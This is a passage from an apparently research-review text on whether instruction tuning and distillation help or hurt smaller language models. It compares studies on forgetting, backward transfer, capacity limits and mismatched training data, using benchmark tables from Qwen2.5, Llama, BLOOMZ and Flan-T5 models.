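Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Demystifying Instruction Mixing for Fine-tuning Large Language Models* that larger models make better use of diverse instructions. They took 20,000 examples each from P3 (T0's data), Alpaca (general requests) and CodeAlpaca (programming). They tuned the 7B and 13B versions of Meta's decoder-only LLaMA-2 on all seven combinations of these datasets and tested the resulting models zero-shot. The table shows four of the eight conditions, including the untuned models.

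| Tuning data | Average of six benchmarks, 7B | Average, 13B | MMLU, 7B | MMLU, 13B | HumanEval, 7B | HumanEval, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 54.6 | 58.8 | 40.8 | 52.1 | 13.7 | 15.4 |
| P3 | 58.2 | 61.1 | 46.0 | 50.3 | 4.6 | 0.3 |
| Alpaca and CodeAlpaca | 56.1 | 59.5 | 40.4 | 48.7 | 17.5 | 17.1 |
| all three | 57.1 | 61.0 | 43.5 | 50.0 | 16.0 | 20.2 |

Their conclusion rests mainly on HumanEval, where the 13B model did best with all three datasets and the 7B model did best with two. But the 7B model's two results in the last rows differ by only 1.5 points, about two or three of the 164 problems. Wang, Li and colleagues note that two sizes are too few to settle the matter.

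Their other tests give the idea little support. On MMLU, the 13B model fell below its untuned score with all seven dataset combinations, while the 7B model improved with six. GPT-4 also rated the models' chat answers out of 100, and adding P3 to the other two datasets lowered the rating by 1.6 points at 7B and 4.2 at 13B.

Tuning only on P3, which has short answers, severely damaged programming ability at both 7B and 13B, and the 13B model ended lower than the 7B model despite starting higher. Tuning on short answers without any code had caused a similar loss in BLOOMZ at 176B.

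The 7B model is nevertheless stronger evidence than T0 or BLOOMZ that small models can gain, because its untuned scores were well above chance on several benchmarks and could have fallen. All seven combinations still raised its six-benchmark average. Tuning on Alpaca alone, which consists of general requests instead of benchmark tasks, added 2.3 points at 7B and 2.2 at 13B, so the gain barely changed with size, at least over this narrow range.

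### Little improvement in Flan-T5 from 3B to 11B

A larger tuned model does not always do better, even within one family. In *Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models*, Ni, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested Flan-T5 models from 80M to 11B parameters on relation extraction, which means identifying how two named things in a sentence are related, for example whether a person works for an organisation.

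Flan-T5 received the same sentences in two formats, either with a direct instruction to classify the relationship, which was new to it, or as a multiple-choice question, which was familiar. Scores generally rose with model size up to 780M parameters, but the pattern was uneven beyond that. The table compares the two largest models by F1, which rewards finding the right relationships and penalizes reporting wrong ones.

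| Dataset | Familiar format, 3B | Familiar format, 11B | New format, 3B | New format, 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED | 51.6 | 53.2 | 55.7 | 49.1 |
| RETACRED | 65.1 | 66.8 | 50.6 | 49.8 |
| TACREV | 53.7 | 51.5 | 56.8 | 51.3 |
| SemEval | 35.6 | 35.0 | 30.9 | 16.1 |
| Average | 51.5 | 51.6 | 48.5 | 41.6 |

From 3B to 11B, the average stayed level with the familiar format but fell by about 7 points with the new one. SemEval accounted for roughly half of that drop.

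Ni and colleagues did not test untuned T5, so their results show how tuned scores change with size but not whether tuning raised or lowered them. On MMLU, Flan-T5's gain also grew little from 3B to 11B, by 1.5 points, but on BBH it grew by 3.3. The levelling-off thus depends on the task and may be weak evidence about instruction tuning in general.

By the end of 2023, it was clear that instruction tuning does not necessarily hurt small models. The 8B Flan-PaLM and the 7B LLaMA-2 had improved on far broader tests than FLAN's original size comparison used, and smaller models had improved from weaker starting points. FLAN's crossover between 8B and 68B is therefore specific to the models, data and tests in that experiment. Whether the gain grows with size depends on how well the untuned model's answers already reflect what it learned in pretraining and on how closely the test resembles the tuning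 data.

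## Whether smaller models forget more when they are tuned

Fine-tuning changes the parameters that hold what a model learned in pretraining, so it can overwrite some of that knowledge. If small models lose more of it than large ones, the same training could lower small models' scores while raising those of large models. Bai and colleagues partly attributed their RLHF results to this.

Forgetting $F$ is only half of what determines a model's gain, though. The other half is backward transfer $BT$, the share of questions it answers correctly only after tuning:

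$$G = BT - F.$$

A small model can therefore end up below its base model because it forgets more, because it learns less, or both.

### Image classifiers

Researchers usually study forgetting by training a network on one task, then on another, and then testing it on the first again. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, did this mostly with image classifiers. They pretrained networks of several sizes on about 14 million labelled images, then trained each one to distinguish aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, and after that dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks.

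A transformer with 5.7M parameters lost about 6.5% in accuracy on the first group while learning the second, whereas one with 86.7M parameters lost less than half a percent. Larger ResNets, an older type of image network, also forgot less than smaller ones, across sizes from 14M to 62.6M parameters. The trend also held for other images, such as flowers, car models and house numbers.

Larger networks forgot less only if they had been pretrained. Networks trained from scratch forgot far more, and the larger ones did no better than the smaller ones. To check whether the pretrained networks forgot less only because they were better at the first task, the researchers stopped their training on it early, so that both kinds of network had the same accuracy. The pretrained networks still forgot less. Longer pretraining and more pretraining images also reduced forgetting. FLAN's 68B and 137B models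 had seen more text than its 8B model, so if they forgot less, their extra pretraining may have contributed as well as their size.

Large pretrained networks may forget less because they keep different classes further apart internally. Ramasesh and colleagues measured how much a network's internal responses to different classes overlapped, with zero meaning no overlap. In one ResNet, the average overlap was 0.907 after training from scratch and 0.466 with pretraining. Among pretrained networks, larger ones had less overlap. With less overlap, changing how a network responds to dogs should disturb its response to cats less. The researchers consider this at most a partial explanation.

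Their evidence on language models was preliminary. They trained decoder-only models with 57M to 8.6B parameters on film reviews and then on Wikipedia. The best combined accuracy on the two kinds of text improved with model size. But larger models predict both kinds of text better, so their combined accuracy could be higher even if they forgot just as much.

### Points lost and shares lost

In most of these experiments, the networks forgot something they had learned in fine-tuning, but the explanation for language models concerns what those models learned in pretraining. Ramasesh and colleagues also tested for forgetting from pretraining, by measuring accuracy on the pretraining images before and after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 (the ten everyday classes above) or on house numbers.

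| Network | Before | After CIFAR-10 | Points lost | Share lost | After house numbers | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 5.7M | 27.2 | 18.6 | 8.6 | 32% | 0.9 | 26.3 | 97% |
| Transformer, 19.6M | 37.0 | 32.2 | 4.8 | 13% | 7.8 | 29.2 | 79% |
| Transformer, 86.7M | 47.7 | 43.0 | 4.7 | 10% | 30.2 | 17.4 | 37% |
| ResNet, 14.0M | 37.9 | 12.3 | 25.5 | 67% | 0.0 | 37.9 | 100% |
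| ResNet, 62.6M | 44.6 | 20.8 | 23.8 | 53% | 0.3 | 44.3 | 99% |

The losses here are much larger than those in the tests with two fine-tuning tasks. Whether larger networks forgot less also depends on how forgetting is measured. After fine-tuning on house numbers, the 19.6M transformer had lost more accuracy points than the 5.7M one, but a smaller share of its original accuracy. The larger ResNet lost 6 more points than the smaller one because it had started higher and both lost nearly all their accuracy.

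The number of points a model loses shows how much worse it has become for its users. The share of its score lost is better for judging whether a small model retains what it knows less well than a large one, because a model that knows little cannot lose many points. On multiple-choice tests, this share also needs a correction for guessing.

### BLOOMZ models that forgot more as they grew

In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) found the opposite trend in language models. They trained instruction-tuned BLOOMZ models with 1.1B to 7.1B parameters on five writing tasks, one after another: simplifying text, producing empathetic dialogue, asking questions about a passage, explaining how sentences relate, and writing headlines.

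Their measure of forgetting is the drop in score as a percentage of the score before training, averaged over all five stages. It rose from 9.5% at 1.1B parameters to 18.4% at 7.1B on MMLU, and from 6.7% to 13.6% on six reasoning datasets. The next table instead compares scores before the first task and after the last, on MMLU and on RACE, a reading test based on school exams. Both tests have four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. The last column uses only the part of the RACE score above 25%.

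| Model | MMLU | Points lost | RACE | Points lost | Share of score lost | Share above chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | 27.2 → 23.8 | 3.4 | 36.8 → 27.3 | 9.5 | 26% | 81% |
| 1.7B | 28.7 → 24.5 | 4.2 | 42.7 → 30.1 | 12.6 | 29% | 71% |
| 3B | 30.0 → 24.3 | 5.8 | 48.3 → 31.4 | 16.9 | 35% | 73% |
| 7.1B | 33.1 → 25.6 | 7.5 | 48.8 → 33.1 | 15.7 | 32% | 66% |

Luo and colleagues suggest that larger models forgot more because they performed better before tuning and so had more to lose. The MMLU scores fit this explanation well, since all four models ended close to chance and the differences in points lost come almost entirely from their starting scores.

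On RACE, the 7.1B model lost more points than the 1.1B model and a larger share of its raw score, but a smaller share of its score above chance. So although larger models lost more correct answers, the experiment doesn't show that they retain knowledge less well.

Some of the losses probably came from how the models answered rather than from lost knowledge. The 3.7B version of mT0 fell from 31.0% to 20.1% on MMLU. A model with no knowledge that guessed evenly would still score 25%, so mT0 must also have developed a bias towards wrong options or some other problem with answering.

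Luo and colleagues also concluded that general instruction tuning protects a model from forgetting during later training. LLaMA-7B fell from 37.3% to 24.1% on MMLU, while Alpaca, the same model after tuning on 52,000 general instructions, fell only from 39.3% to 29.9%. The opposite happened with the 7.1B BLOOM and BLOOMZ on RACE, where BLOOM lost 6.7 points and BLOOMZ lost 15.7. BLOOMZ still finished slightly higher, so this is another case in which the model with the higher starting score lost more.

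This experiment is a harsher test of forgetting than ordinary instruction tuning. It trained BLOOMZ on one narrow task at a time without returning to earlier ones, whereas FLAN mixed about 40 tasks together. FLAN's small models may therefore have forgotten much less.

### Forgetting at a fixed model size

The amount and method of tuning also affect forgetting. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) found that forgetting grew as a power law in the number of parameters tuned and the number of update steps. The study used low-rank adapters, which leave the original parameters fixed and train a small set of added ones. The law therefore counts only the added parameters, so it does not imply that larger models forget more.

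FLAN tuned every model for 30,000 steps, so the number of steps alone cannot explain why only the smaller ones got worse. If the law extended to tuning whole models, it would predict more forgetting in FLAN's larger models, because more of their parameters changed. Forgetting could then explain FLAN's results only if the greater robustness of large models outweighed the effect of changing more parameters.

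Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, treated the capability lost in RLHF as forgetting. They reduced it by averaging the parameters from before and after RLHF:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{before}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{after}}.$$

A larger $\alpha$ keeps the model closer to its earlier state. Of the methods tested, averaging gave the best compromise between keeping old abilities and keeping the benefits of RLHF. But this does not prove RLHF had overwritten knowledge. Moving the parameters partway back would also restore the model's earlier way of answering, which might be all that RLHF had changed.

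Averaging does not always work either. Harmon and colleagues tried it on three 7B models and found a small overall improvement in only one. When averaged, another of the models, OpenThinker3, often repeated words and phrases without reaching an answer. They suspect that training had moved its parameters too far for averaging to work.

Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting than supervised tuning. *Retaining by Doing* reports this for Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic, with reinforcement learning doing as well as or better than supervised tuning on the task being trained. If the same holds for RLHF, forgetting is a less obvious explanation for the severe losses in Anthropic's small models, which were trained with RLHF without supervised tuning on demonstrations.

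Changing how a small model is pretrained can make it forget much less when it is tuned, without making it larger. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* tested pretraining methods that make a model less sensitive to small changes in its parameters. In models with 20M to 150M parameters, these methods reduced later forgetting by up to 80%. In a 1B model, a short extra phase of such training reduced forgetting after tuning on mathematics by 31%.

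How much a network forgets may also depend on its shape. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) found that width, the number of units in each layer, has a large effect.

### Correcting individual answers for guessing

The question-by-question counts by Harmon and colleagues are the most detailed evidence on forgetting in recent language models. To correct them for guessing, the researchers estimate how much forgetting to expect by chance. With $k$ options and accuracies $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$ before and after training, this is

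$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}).$$

The fraction estimates the share of questions the model guessed correctly before training, and the other factor is the share it answers wrongly afterwards. The researchers subtract $F_{\text{chance}}$ from the observed forgetting and set any negative result to zero.

In their example, accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, with observed forgetting of 10%. The formula estimates that 6.7% of questions were answered correctly by luck before training. Multiplying this by the 30% of questions answered wrong afterwards gives 2%, and subtracting that from the observed 10% gives a corrected forgetting of 8%. The paper gives about 6% in both its October 2025 version and the version Harmon and colleagues published at the ICLR 2026 conference, which appears to be a slip.

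More importantly, the formula treats questions guessed correctly before training as no more likely than others to be answered wrongly afterwards. In practice, questions that are too hard for the base model are often too hard for the tuned one. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of four-option questions, guesses on the other 40% both before and after training, and forgets nothing. Its accuracy is 70% both times. Guessing alone changes 7.5% of all answers from right to wrong, but the formula subtracts only 3%, so the model appears to have forgotten 4.5% of the answers.

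For a model that knows a share $s$ of the answers, this remainder is $\tfrac{3}{16}s(1-s)$, which is largest when the model knows half of them. The correction for backward transfer uses the same formula and leaves the same error, so the errors cancel in the gain, but they remain in comparisons of forgetting between model sizes.

### Instruction tuning in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1

Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 pairs of models, each consisting of a model before and after some stage of training. The October 2025 version of their paper used 12 benchmarks, divided into nearly 100 subjects. The instruction-tuning pairs came from Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Coder (a version further pretrained on code) and Meta's Llama 3.1.

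The table uses the totals from Harmon and colleagues, corrected for guessing. The fourth column shows forgetting divided by the share of answers known before tuning, and the sixth shows backward transfer divided by the share not known before tuning.

| Model | Known before | Forgetting | Share of known forgotten | Backward transfer | Share of unknown gained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.2 | 8.5 | 17% | 10.5 | 21% | +2.0 |
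| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.6 | 8.2 | 14% | 11.0 | 27% | +2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7 | 8.0 | 11% | 8.9 | 29% | +0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.3 | 6.7 | 9% | 8.2 | 30% | +1.5 |
| Coder 3B | 48.2 | 13.0 | 27% | 7.4 | 14% | −5.6 |
| Coder 7B | 57.6 | 10.9 | 19% | 9.3 | 22% | −1.6 |
| Coder 14B | 66.2 | 8.9 | 13% | 8.6 | 25% | −0.3 |
| Coder 32B | 72.2 | 8.4 | 12% | 7.6 | 27% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.5 | 10.8 | 20% | 11.4 | 25% | +0.6 |

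In both Qwen families, larger models forgot less, and the decline was steeper when forgetting was measured as a share of what the model had known before tuning. The data include only one size of Llama 3.1, so the trend can't be checked in that family.

The paper's key findings state that backward transfer falls with model size, but its text on instruction tuning states that it rises. The published version from Harmon and colleagues still contains both statements, although its figure caption and their project page both describe a fall. The totals fall with size in Qwen2.5 from 7B upwards and show no steady trend in Qwen2.5-Coder. Larger models had fewer wrong answers for tuning to correct, but backward transfer as a share of those answers rose with size in both families.

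In the general Qwen2.5 models, forgetting fell by 1.8 points from 3B to 32B, but backward transfer also fell, by 2.3 points, so the gain stayed about the same. The Coder models fit the explanation better. Their loss shrank from 5.6 points at 3B to 0.8 at 32B, almost entirely because the larger models forgot less. The 3B Coder is a recent example of a small model that scored clearly lower after instruction tuning.

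The prompts may have contributed to that loss. The base models received solved examples to teach them the answer format, while the tuned models received only instructions. The 3B Coder's scores fell most on logic, language and culture, and hardly at all on science and technology. If tuning had mainly erased facts, its science scores should have fallen more. The small model may instead have struggled to answer in the required format.

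Different prompts could also have inflated some of the gains. The tuned models reasoned step by step before answering, but on MMLU the base models had to answer without reasoning. This would favour the tuned models in mathematics, where backward transfer was high (16 to 19 points in the general Qwen2.5 models).

### How firm the trend with size is

The totals hide large differences between subjects. These are the figures for forgetting in the general Qwen2.5 models.

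| Category | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 7.0 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Logic | 10.9 | 8.4 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| Liberal arts | 8.7 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Science and technology | 6.5 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Mathematics | 7.7 | 4.2 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Language | 8.7 | 9.2 | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| Culture | 11.7 | 16.5 | 14.0 | 15.2 |
| Knowledge and question answering | 6.8 | 15.0 | 23.4 | 15.3 |

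Forgetting fell steadily in common sense and logic, and also fell in the academic subjects. It rose between 3B and 32B in the knowledge category. That category's name is misleading, because it combines two MMLU subjects with questions about short stories and an object-counting task. The culture category consists of only two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, on sports and film recommendations. A change in how a model handles one unusual task can therefore greatly affect either category.

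The overall trend depends on how one combines the categories. A plain average of the eight categories gives 8.5, 8.8, 9.0 and 7.7 from the smallest model to the largest, so it does not fall steadily. The same average for the Coder models still falls, from 13.0 to 9.1.

Guessing could also explain part of the trend. If all the questions had four options and a model guessed evenly on those it didn't know, guessing would still produce about 4.7 points of apparent forgetting after the correction for the 3B Qwen2.5 model and 3.8 for the 32B one. The 0.9-point difference is half of the observed fall in forgetting. This is a rough upper estimate, because models don't guess evenly and often repeat the same wrong answer. INTELLECT-2, a 32B model that seems to have changed very little in its last stage of training, had apparent forgetting of only 1.3%.

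Another set of models in the study avoids the mismatch in prompts. The s1.1 models are instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models trained further on a small set of reasoning examples, and the researchers tested them zero-shot both before and after this training. Forgetting was 7.7% at 7B, 5.3% at 14B and 3.9% at 32B. As a share of the questions answered correctly before the training, it fell from 12% at 7B to 5% at 32B. Guessing is unlikely to account for a difference this large. These results are better evidence than the totals for the general Qwen2.5 models that larger models forget less, although the gains were positive at every size.

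The type of training data mattered more when there was more of it. Forgetting was 28.8% for OpenMath2, an 8B Llama model trained on a large amount of mathematics. For two Nemotron models trained on programming, it was 17.7% at 7B and 14.9% at 14B, but some of their apparent errors occurred because they put the answer in Python code.

### Losses that forgetting does not explain

If a model answers knowledge questions well before training and worse afterwards, even with a suitable prompt, it has plausibly forgotten some of what it knew. Larger Qwen2.5 models forgot less in the liberal arts and sciences, which would help them keep their scores. But small models can still improve overall if tuning helps them answer enough other questions, as the general Qwen2.5 models did at 3B.

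Forgetting is a weaker explanation for FLAN, whose small models probably had little accuracy to lose on the held-out tasks. The comparison was also zero-shot, and an apparent loss may disappear when the prompt includes solved examples, as it did for the 6B InstructGPT model on SQuADv2. Harmon and colleagues cite Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), who found that fine-tuning mainly changes which task a model infers from a prompt and does not erase its ability to do the original one.

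*CapTrack* (2026) separately tests what a model can do, how it behaves by default, and whether it keeps to a required format. A small model could get worse on any of these after tuning, but only a loss of ability would be evidence that tuning had overwritten its knowledge.

In the experiment by Askell and colleagues, a prompt lowered small models' coding scores without changing any parameters, so forgetting cannot explain the drop. The InstructGPT results for plain RLHF also don't fit a general tendency for small models to forget more, because the 175B model had the largest losses in reading comprehension.

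## Limited capacity, interference and training data made for larger models

The original explanation for FLAN's result was that a small model lacks the capacity for both the tuning tasks and a general ability to follow instructions. Counting forgotten answers can't test this, because a model may overwrite old knowledge even when it has spare capacity. Two studies from 2026 examined limited capacity more directly, one in pretraining and one in fine-tuning. Small models may instead have enough capacity but learn badly from data made by or for larger models.

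### What more data cannot make up for

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, start from a standard formula for a language model's loss, its average error in predicting text. With $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, the loss is

$$L(N,D) = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$A$ and $B$ are constants, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are about 0.46 and 0.51. No model can remove $L_0$. Unlimited data would remove the last term but leave $A/N^{\alpha}$, so each model size has a minimum loss that more text can't lower.

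With a limited amount of text, a larger model can reach a lower loss than a small model can reach with any amount. When developers divide their computing power optimally between parameters and data, a rough calculation from the formula puts the data term at about 0.9 times the parameter term, so the large model's loss above $L_0$ is about $1.9A/N^{\alpha}$. A model with less than about a quarter as many parameters can never match that loss, but one closer in size can catch up by training on more text.

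Researchers fitted the formula to finite training runs, and it may not hold for unlimited data. Huang and colleagues therefore use this argument only as motivation. The argument also doesn't show which abilities the small model would lack.

### Two tasks sharing a fixed number of features

Huang and colleagues built a simplified network for which they could calculate the best solution. It learns up to 32 tasks at once, and in each task it predicts some numbers from others. Each task depends on its own features, which are particular combinations of the input numbers. Across all the tasks, the network can represent only as many features as its width.

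The utility of feature $j$ of task $k$ is

$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the task's share of the training data and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is how much the feature reduces the error on that task. A network with room for $N$ features has the lowest total loss when it keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility.

Suppose task A makes up 80% of the data and task B 20%. Each task has four features, which remove 10, 6, 3 and 1 units of error, or 20 in total. Multiplying these by each task's share of the data gives utilities of 8, 4.8, 2.4 and 0.8 for A, and 2, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for B. The table shows what networks of different widths would learn in this invented case.

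| Width | Features kept for A | Features kept for B | Share of A learned | Share of B learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 95% | 0% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 95% | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 95% | 80% |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 100% |

The network with three features learns nothing about B, although it could learn 95% of B if that were its only task. If B's share of the data rose to 40%, B's most useful feature would have a utility of 4, more than the 3.6 of A's second feature. The network would then learn half of B, and the share of A that it learns would fall to 80%. A small model can therefore learn a rare task if the data contain more of it, but it will learn less of other tasks.

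Complex tasks are also at a disadvantage because their signal is spread over more features. If each of B's four features removed 5 units of error, the network with four features would learn only 25% of B instead of 50%.

The trained networks' losses closely matched those that Huang and colleagues had calculated. Even after a million training steps, ten times the usual number, the networks had not learned the tasks that did not fit.

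### How frequent tasks overwrite rare ones

Even a narrow network trains repeatedly on examples of the rare task. Each one moves the network's parameters slightly towards solving that task, but the next examples of frequent tasks move them back.

Huang and colleagues analyse a network with a single neuron and two unrelated tasks. The neuron points at an angle $\theta$ from the direction that solves task A and $90° - \theta$ from the one that solves task B. The error is $\sin^2\theta$ on A and $\cos^2\theta$ on B. A training step on A changes the angle by about $-\eta\sin 2\theta$ and a step on B by about $+\eta\sin 2\theta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $\eta$ is 0.01 and $\theta$ is small, 100 steps on A shrink the angle to about 13% of what it was, since $0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$. By the next example of B, the neuron has lost almost all its progress on that task. With two neurons,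 each can specialise in one task.

In a wider network, frequent tasks also cause less disturbance once the network has mastered them. Huang and colleagues prove that

$$\|G_F\| \le 2\sqrt{\lambda_1\,\delta_F},$$

where $G_F$ is the gradient from the frequent tasks (the change they call for in the shared features), $\delta_F$ is the part of those tasks still to be learned, and $\lambda_1$ is the utility of their strongest feature. As $\delta_F$ approaches zero, the frequent tasks hardly change the network any more, so what it has learned about a rare task can build up. A narrow network never gets that far.

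To test this, the researchers withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then presented many examples of it in one batch, keeping its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned something from each batch but lost it before the next, while wide networks retained enough to improve from one batch to the next. The longer gaps must therefore have caused the narrow networks' worse results.

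### Language models from 4M to 4B parameters

Huang and colleagues then pretrained open OLMo-style language models with 4M, 20M, 300M, 1B and 4B parameters on up to 210B tokens. They mixed two artificial tasks into the text, each using 100 random tokens with hidden values from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model is given two of these tokens and has to predict a label that depends on which value is lower. For example, in the training item "address analyze pony", the label "pony" means that "address" has the lower value. In the addition task, the model has to predict the token whose value is the sum of the two given values, starting again from 0 after 99.

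The researchers trained on half of the 10,000 possible pairs and tested on the rest, so a model could not succeed by memorising. They varied how often task items appeared, from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than small ones. Only the larger models learned the rule for addition, and only when the task was frequent enough.

With 10 to 100 comparison items per batch, the loss on this task fell similarly for models of every size as they got better at predicting ordinary text. With one item per batch, the smaller models stopped improving, one after another, while the larger ones continued, so limited size mattered most for rare tasks. As in the simplified network, longer gaps between items worsened results even when the overall frequency was the same.

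The gradients also fit the explanation. Huang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the changes that training on ordinary text would make to the most relevant neurons and the changes that would improve the comparison task. A similarity of zero means the two sets of changes are unrelated. It averaged 0.10 in the 20M model, with a spread of 0.09, and was practically zero in the 1B model, with a spread of 0.02. Ordinary text therefore kept disturbing the small model's progress on the task but barely affected the larger model's.

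These experiments varied the frequency of tasks but not their complexity, and included no model trained on far more text than usual for its size. Huang and colleagues present interference as one of several compatible reasons why size helps. Larger models can also represent more complex solutions and learn more from each example.

### From pretraining to instruction tuning

Huang and colleagues studied only pretraining, so applying their results to instruction tuning is an inference. The results do suggest how tuning could make a small model worse than its own base model, which the original capacity explanation left unclear. FLAN's tuning data contained no ordinary pretraining text, so nothing in the training restored the abilities that the tuning disturbed. A large model might master the 40 tasks quickly and change little after that, while a small model that never mastered them would keep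 changing for all 30,000 steps.

The theory does less to explain why a small model would fail to learn to follow instructions. Huang and colleagues assume that the tasks share no features, but reading the instruction is useful in every tuning task. If tasks can share a feature, its utility adds up across them, so following instructions should be among the first things that even a small network learns. This would fit the result for the 250M T5, which did best on MMLU after tuning on the full Flan Collection.

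### Whether small models are full before tuning

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, directly tested whether fine-tuning causes forgetting because a model has run out of storage capacity. They cite estimates that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter, so a small model that trains for long enough should come close to its limit.

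They pretrained models on English text, fine-tuned them on Spanish, and penalised changes in the models' predictions on the earlier kind of text:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{before}}\,\|\,p_{\text{tuned}}).$$

The last term is the KL penalty from RLHF with its two distributions swapped. The text for the penalty, called replay data, can come from the pretraining corpus or from the model before tuning.

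With this penalty, a 6M-parameter model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish only by losing some of its English. In another experiment, larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, but replay reduced forgetting much more than size did.

FLAN's 8B model had been pretrained on only about 15 tokens per parameter, and its 422M model on about 355. By this standard, the 8B model at least was far from its capacity limit. It more likely got worse because the tuning included no replay data to preserve its earlier abilities. The comparison is loose, since learning Spanish differs from learning 40 tasks and the models differ greatly in size. Some newer small models have far less spare capacity, because developers now pretrain on up to 60,000 tokens per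 parameter to get good models that are cheap to run.

Marek and colleagues found that a recent small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, could learn something new with little forgetting. They trained it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its average accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge, but adding a penalty computed on text the model had generated itself prevented almost all of this loss. This form of replay should have helped much less if the model had no spare capacity.

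### Long solutions and strong teachers

Developers often use distillation, which means training a small model, the student, on answers written by a larger one, the teacher. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested whether the best kind of answer to train on depends on the student's size. They used ten instruction-tuned students, from 0.5B to 70B parameters, and problems from the 7,500-problem training set of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics.

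They compared long solutions with short ones using two teachers with 32B parameters. QwQ-32B-Preview writes long solutions that try several approaches and check the work, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct writes brief derivations. They compared strong and weak teachers using Qwen2.5 models with 72B and 3B parameters. Each comparison used only problems that both teachers had solved correctly. The table shows average scores on five mathematics tests, with differences calculated before rounding.

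| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | Difference | Strong teacher | Weak teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 | 16.9 | 20.4 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 | 32.2 | 33.0 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 | 39.7 | 39.4 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 | 48.9 | 42.3 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 | 52.9 | 49.9 | +3.0 |
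| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 | 59.5 | 53.0 | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | −3.7 | 16.5 | 18.5 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | −0.6 | 32.8 | 31.2 | +1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | +3.7 | 25.6 | 25.1 | +0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | +3.8 | 57.6 | 53.3 | +4.3 |

Students of up to 3B did better with short solutions, and students of 7B or more did better with long ones. With long solutions, the 1.5B student scored 10.7 points lower on the 5,000 questions of the MATH test and 7.9 points lower on the 1,319 of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The evidence on the effect of stronger teachers is weaker. Two of the five tests have only 40 and 30 questions but count as much as the others in the average, and five questions on the 40-question test account for 2.5 of the 3.5 points that the 0.5B student lost with the strong teacher. The 1.5B Qwen student did 1.1 points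 better with a larger Llama teacher than with a smaller one.

In one example from Li and colleagues, a small student trained on long solutions repeated the same thoughts without ever stopping, so some of the disadvantage may come from failing to finish. They also found a much smaller disadvantage in a 1.5B Qwen model specialised in mathematics than in the general model of the same size. Whether a student can use long solutions therefore depends on more than its number of parameters, and subject knowledge seems to help.

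The 3B Qwen student averaged 45.9 when trained on one long solution for every four short ones, compared with 43.4 when trained on short solutions alone. Li and colleagues do not report the students' scores before distillation, so their results show which data worked better but not whether any of it produced a gain.

### Separating capacity from mismatch

Easier data, or data from a smaller model, should prevent the decline if small models get worse because the data do not suit them, but not if they get worse because their capacity is limited. Distinguishing these causes requires comparing each small model's performance before and after training.

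Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, made this comparison for the Qwen2.5 students, using Li and colleagues' data and code. Distillation lowered the scores in most cases, whichever teacher's solutions they used. Shorter solutions and a smaller teacher therefore did not generally remove the loss, which suggests that this kind of mismatch is not the whole explanation.

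This does not establish that the students lacked capacity. They had already been instruction-tuned, and the teachers' solutions may have been worse than the data used for that tuning. A 7B student also got worse, but less so when the researchers made fewer updates to its parameters. Too much training could therefore cause a loss even with suitable data and ample capacity.

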